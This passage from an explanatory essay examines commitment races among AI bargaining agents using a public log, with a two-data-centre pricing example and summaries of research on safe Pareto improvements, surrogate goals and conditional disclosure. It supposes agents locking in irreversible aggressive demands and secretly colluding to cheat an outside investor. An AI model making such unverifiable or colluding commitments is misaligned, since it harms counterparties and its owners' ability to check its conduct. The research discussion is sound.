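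Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that each side can see the other's instructions and that the instructions are binding. A log could publish the instructions, but it couldn't show that an AI agent followed them when deciding what to demand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for safe Pareto improvements based on commitments whose breach others can observe afterwards. In one method, the players first commit to a real outcome for each combination of symbolic moves, then choose their moves and reveal them at the same time. A log could record both the commitments and the moves.

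This method wouldn't help the two data centres. In three of the four possible outcomes, they already divide the full $100,000, so the method could improve only the fourth, where they clash. But making a clash less costly would encourage both to hold out.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, suggest bringing in an outside party. The data centres could agree to fill the order even if their demands clash, but in that case to give the whole $100,000 to an investor. This assumes the money is all profit, so filling the order costs them nothing. If clashes happen 4% of the time, the investor should be willing to pay up to $4,000 in advance. At that price, each data centre gains $2,000 whether or not they clash, and a clash is as unattractive as before. But the investor would be cheated if the data centres had secretly agreed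 never to clash. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's methods found improvements much more often than earlier methods did, but they didn't test them on AI agents.

The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, and would then have to negotiate over that. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept the other's choice, because it will often still gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents might demand more because they expect clashes to do less harm, or lock in crude commitments that rule out an improvement later. One kind of improvement gives an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what its owner values. This might work only if the AI adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so it could also reward moving early.

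### Revealing information only to a committed partner

Negotiations can also break down because one side has information that it can't safely reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm the strength of its army. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, so it may keep them out.

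The proposed solution is for each side to commit to a program that reveals the information only if the other side's program has committed to the agreed settlement. For example, the first data centre might have another offer worth $55,000. It could show the offer to the second only if the second's program had committed not to approach the same customer. The second would then know that the first would not accept an even split.

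DiGiovanni and Clifton extend earlier results on conditional commitments to cases like this, where some information is private. As before, the parties can reach many different outcomes, so they can still make incompatible demands. The programs also have to read one another, and each side has to prove that the information it reveals is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton say this much transparency and commitment is beyond current systems.

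### Publishing in batches

Financial exchanges have a similar problem. They usually process orders one at a time, so a trader whose computer reacts to public news slightly sooner can profit from someone else's outdated price. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second and process them together at a single price. Arriving a millisecond earlier within the interval no longer helps, so traders compete on price.

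A log could likewise collect demands for an hour and publish them together. But without a rule for incompatible demands, this would make matters worse. The data centres couldn't see each other's demands within the batch, so two demands for $60,000 would always clash.

The log could likewise make the parties compete on terms. If two demands add up to more than $100,000, the lower one could stand and the other party could get the remainder. A data centre that asked for $60,000 when its rival asked for $59,000 would then receive only $41,000. Each would have a reason to ask for slightly less than the other, until both asked for $50,000.

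Both parties have to accept this rule in advance, and a data centre that expects to win the race has little reason to accept it. The batch also has to be long enough to cover the difference in the agents' speed. A tenth of a second may be enough for trading computers, but if one data centre decides in a minute and the other takes an hour, the faster one will get into an earlier batch. Longer batches would delay ordinary sales, unless the log applied them only to demands.

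### Would capable agents race?

A capable agent could make hasty demands unprofitable. Suppose it accepts a demand for $60,000 slightly less than five times in six and otherwise walks away. The rival making the demand then averages just under $50,000, so it would do better to offer an even split. The agent loses money too, averaging about $33,000 instead of the $40,000 it would get by always accepting. The policy deters only rivals that know about it before they commit, so the agent has to establish it early.

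A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligent AIs would be under little time pressure, because they could finish choosing their commitments before looking at anyone else's. It also proposes graded penalties to keep small disagreements from becoming disasters. Under its rule, two demands for 51% would leave each side with 47%, while two demands for 60% would leave each with 20%. Its author later reported a possibly fatal flaw in the proposal. An agent might still gain by yielding to rivals that had committed without knowing that it would yield, which could restart the race.

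*The Commitment Races problem* addresses the related objection that an AI foolish enough to rush into such commitments would be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but advises against relying on it.

There is little experimental evidence on this question. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tested ways of giving language models surrogate goals through prompts and further training. These methods had little or no effect on which of 197 unrelated statements the models agreed with. The paper didn't test whether models race to commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Neither project measures how the speed of a public log affects agents' behaviour.

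Most commercial promises also aren't demands of this kind. A promise to supply B with 70 machine-hours gives B something it wants and doesn't force B to accept worse terms. Competition limits demands too. If the second data centre could earn $48,000 with another partner, it would reject an offer of $40,000, and the first would gain nothing by committing to $60,000.

Ordinary promises can still create a milder race if earlier log entries take priority. The slower buyer may have to look elsewhere, but someone still uses the machines.
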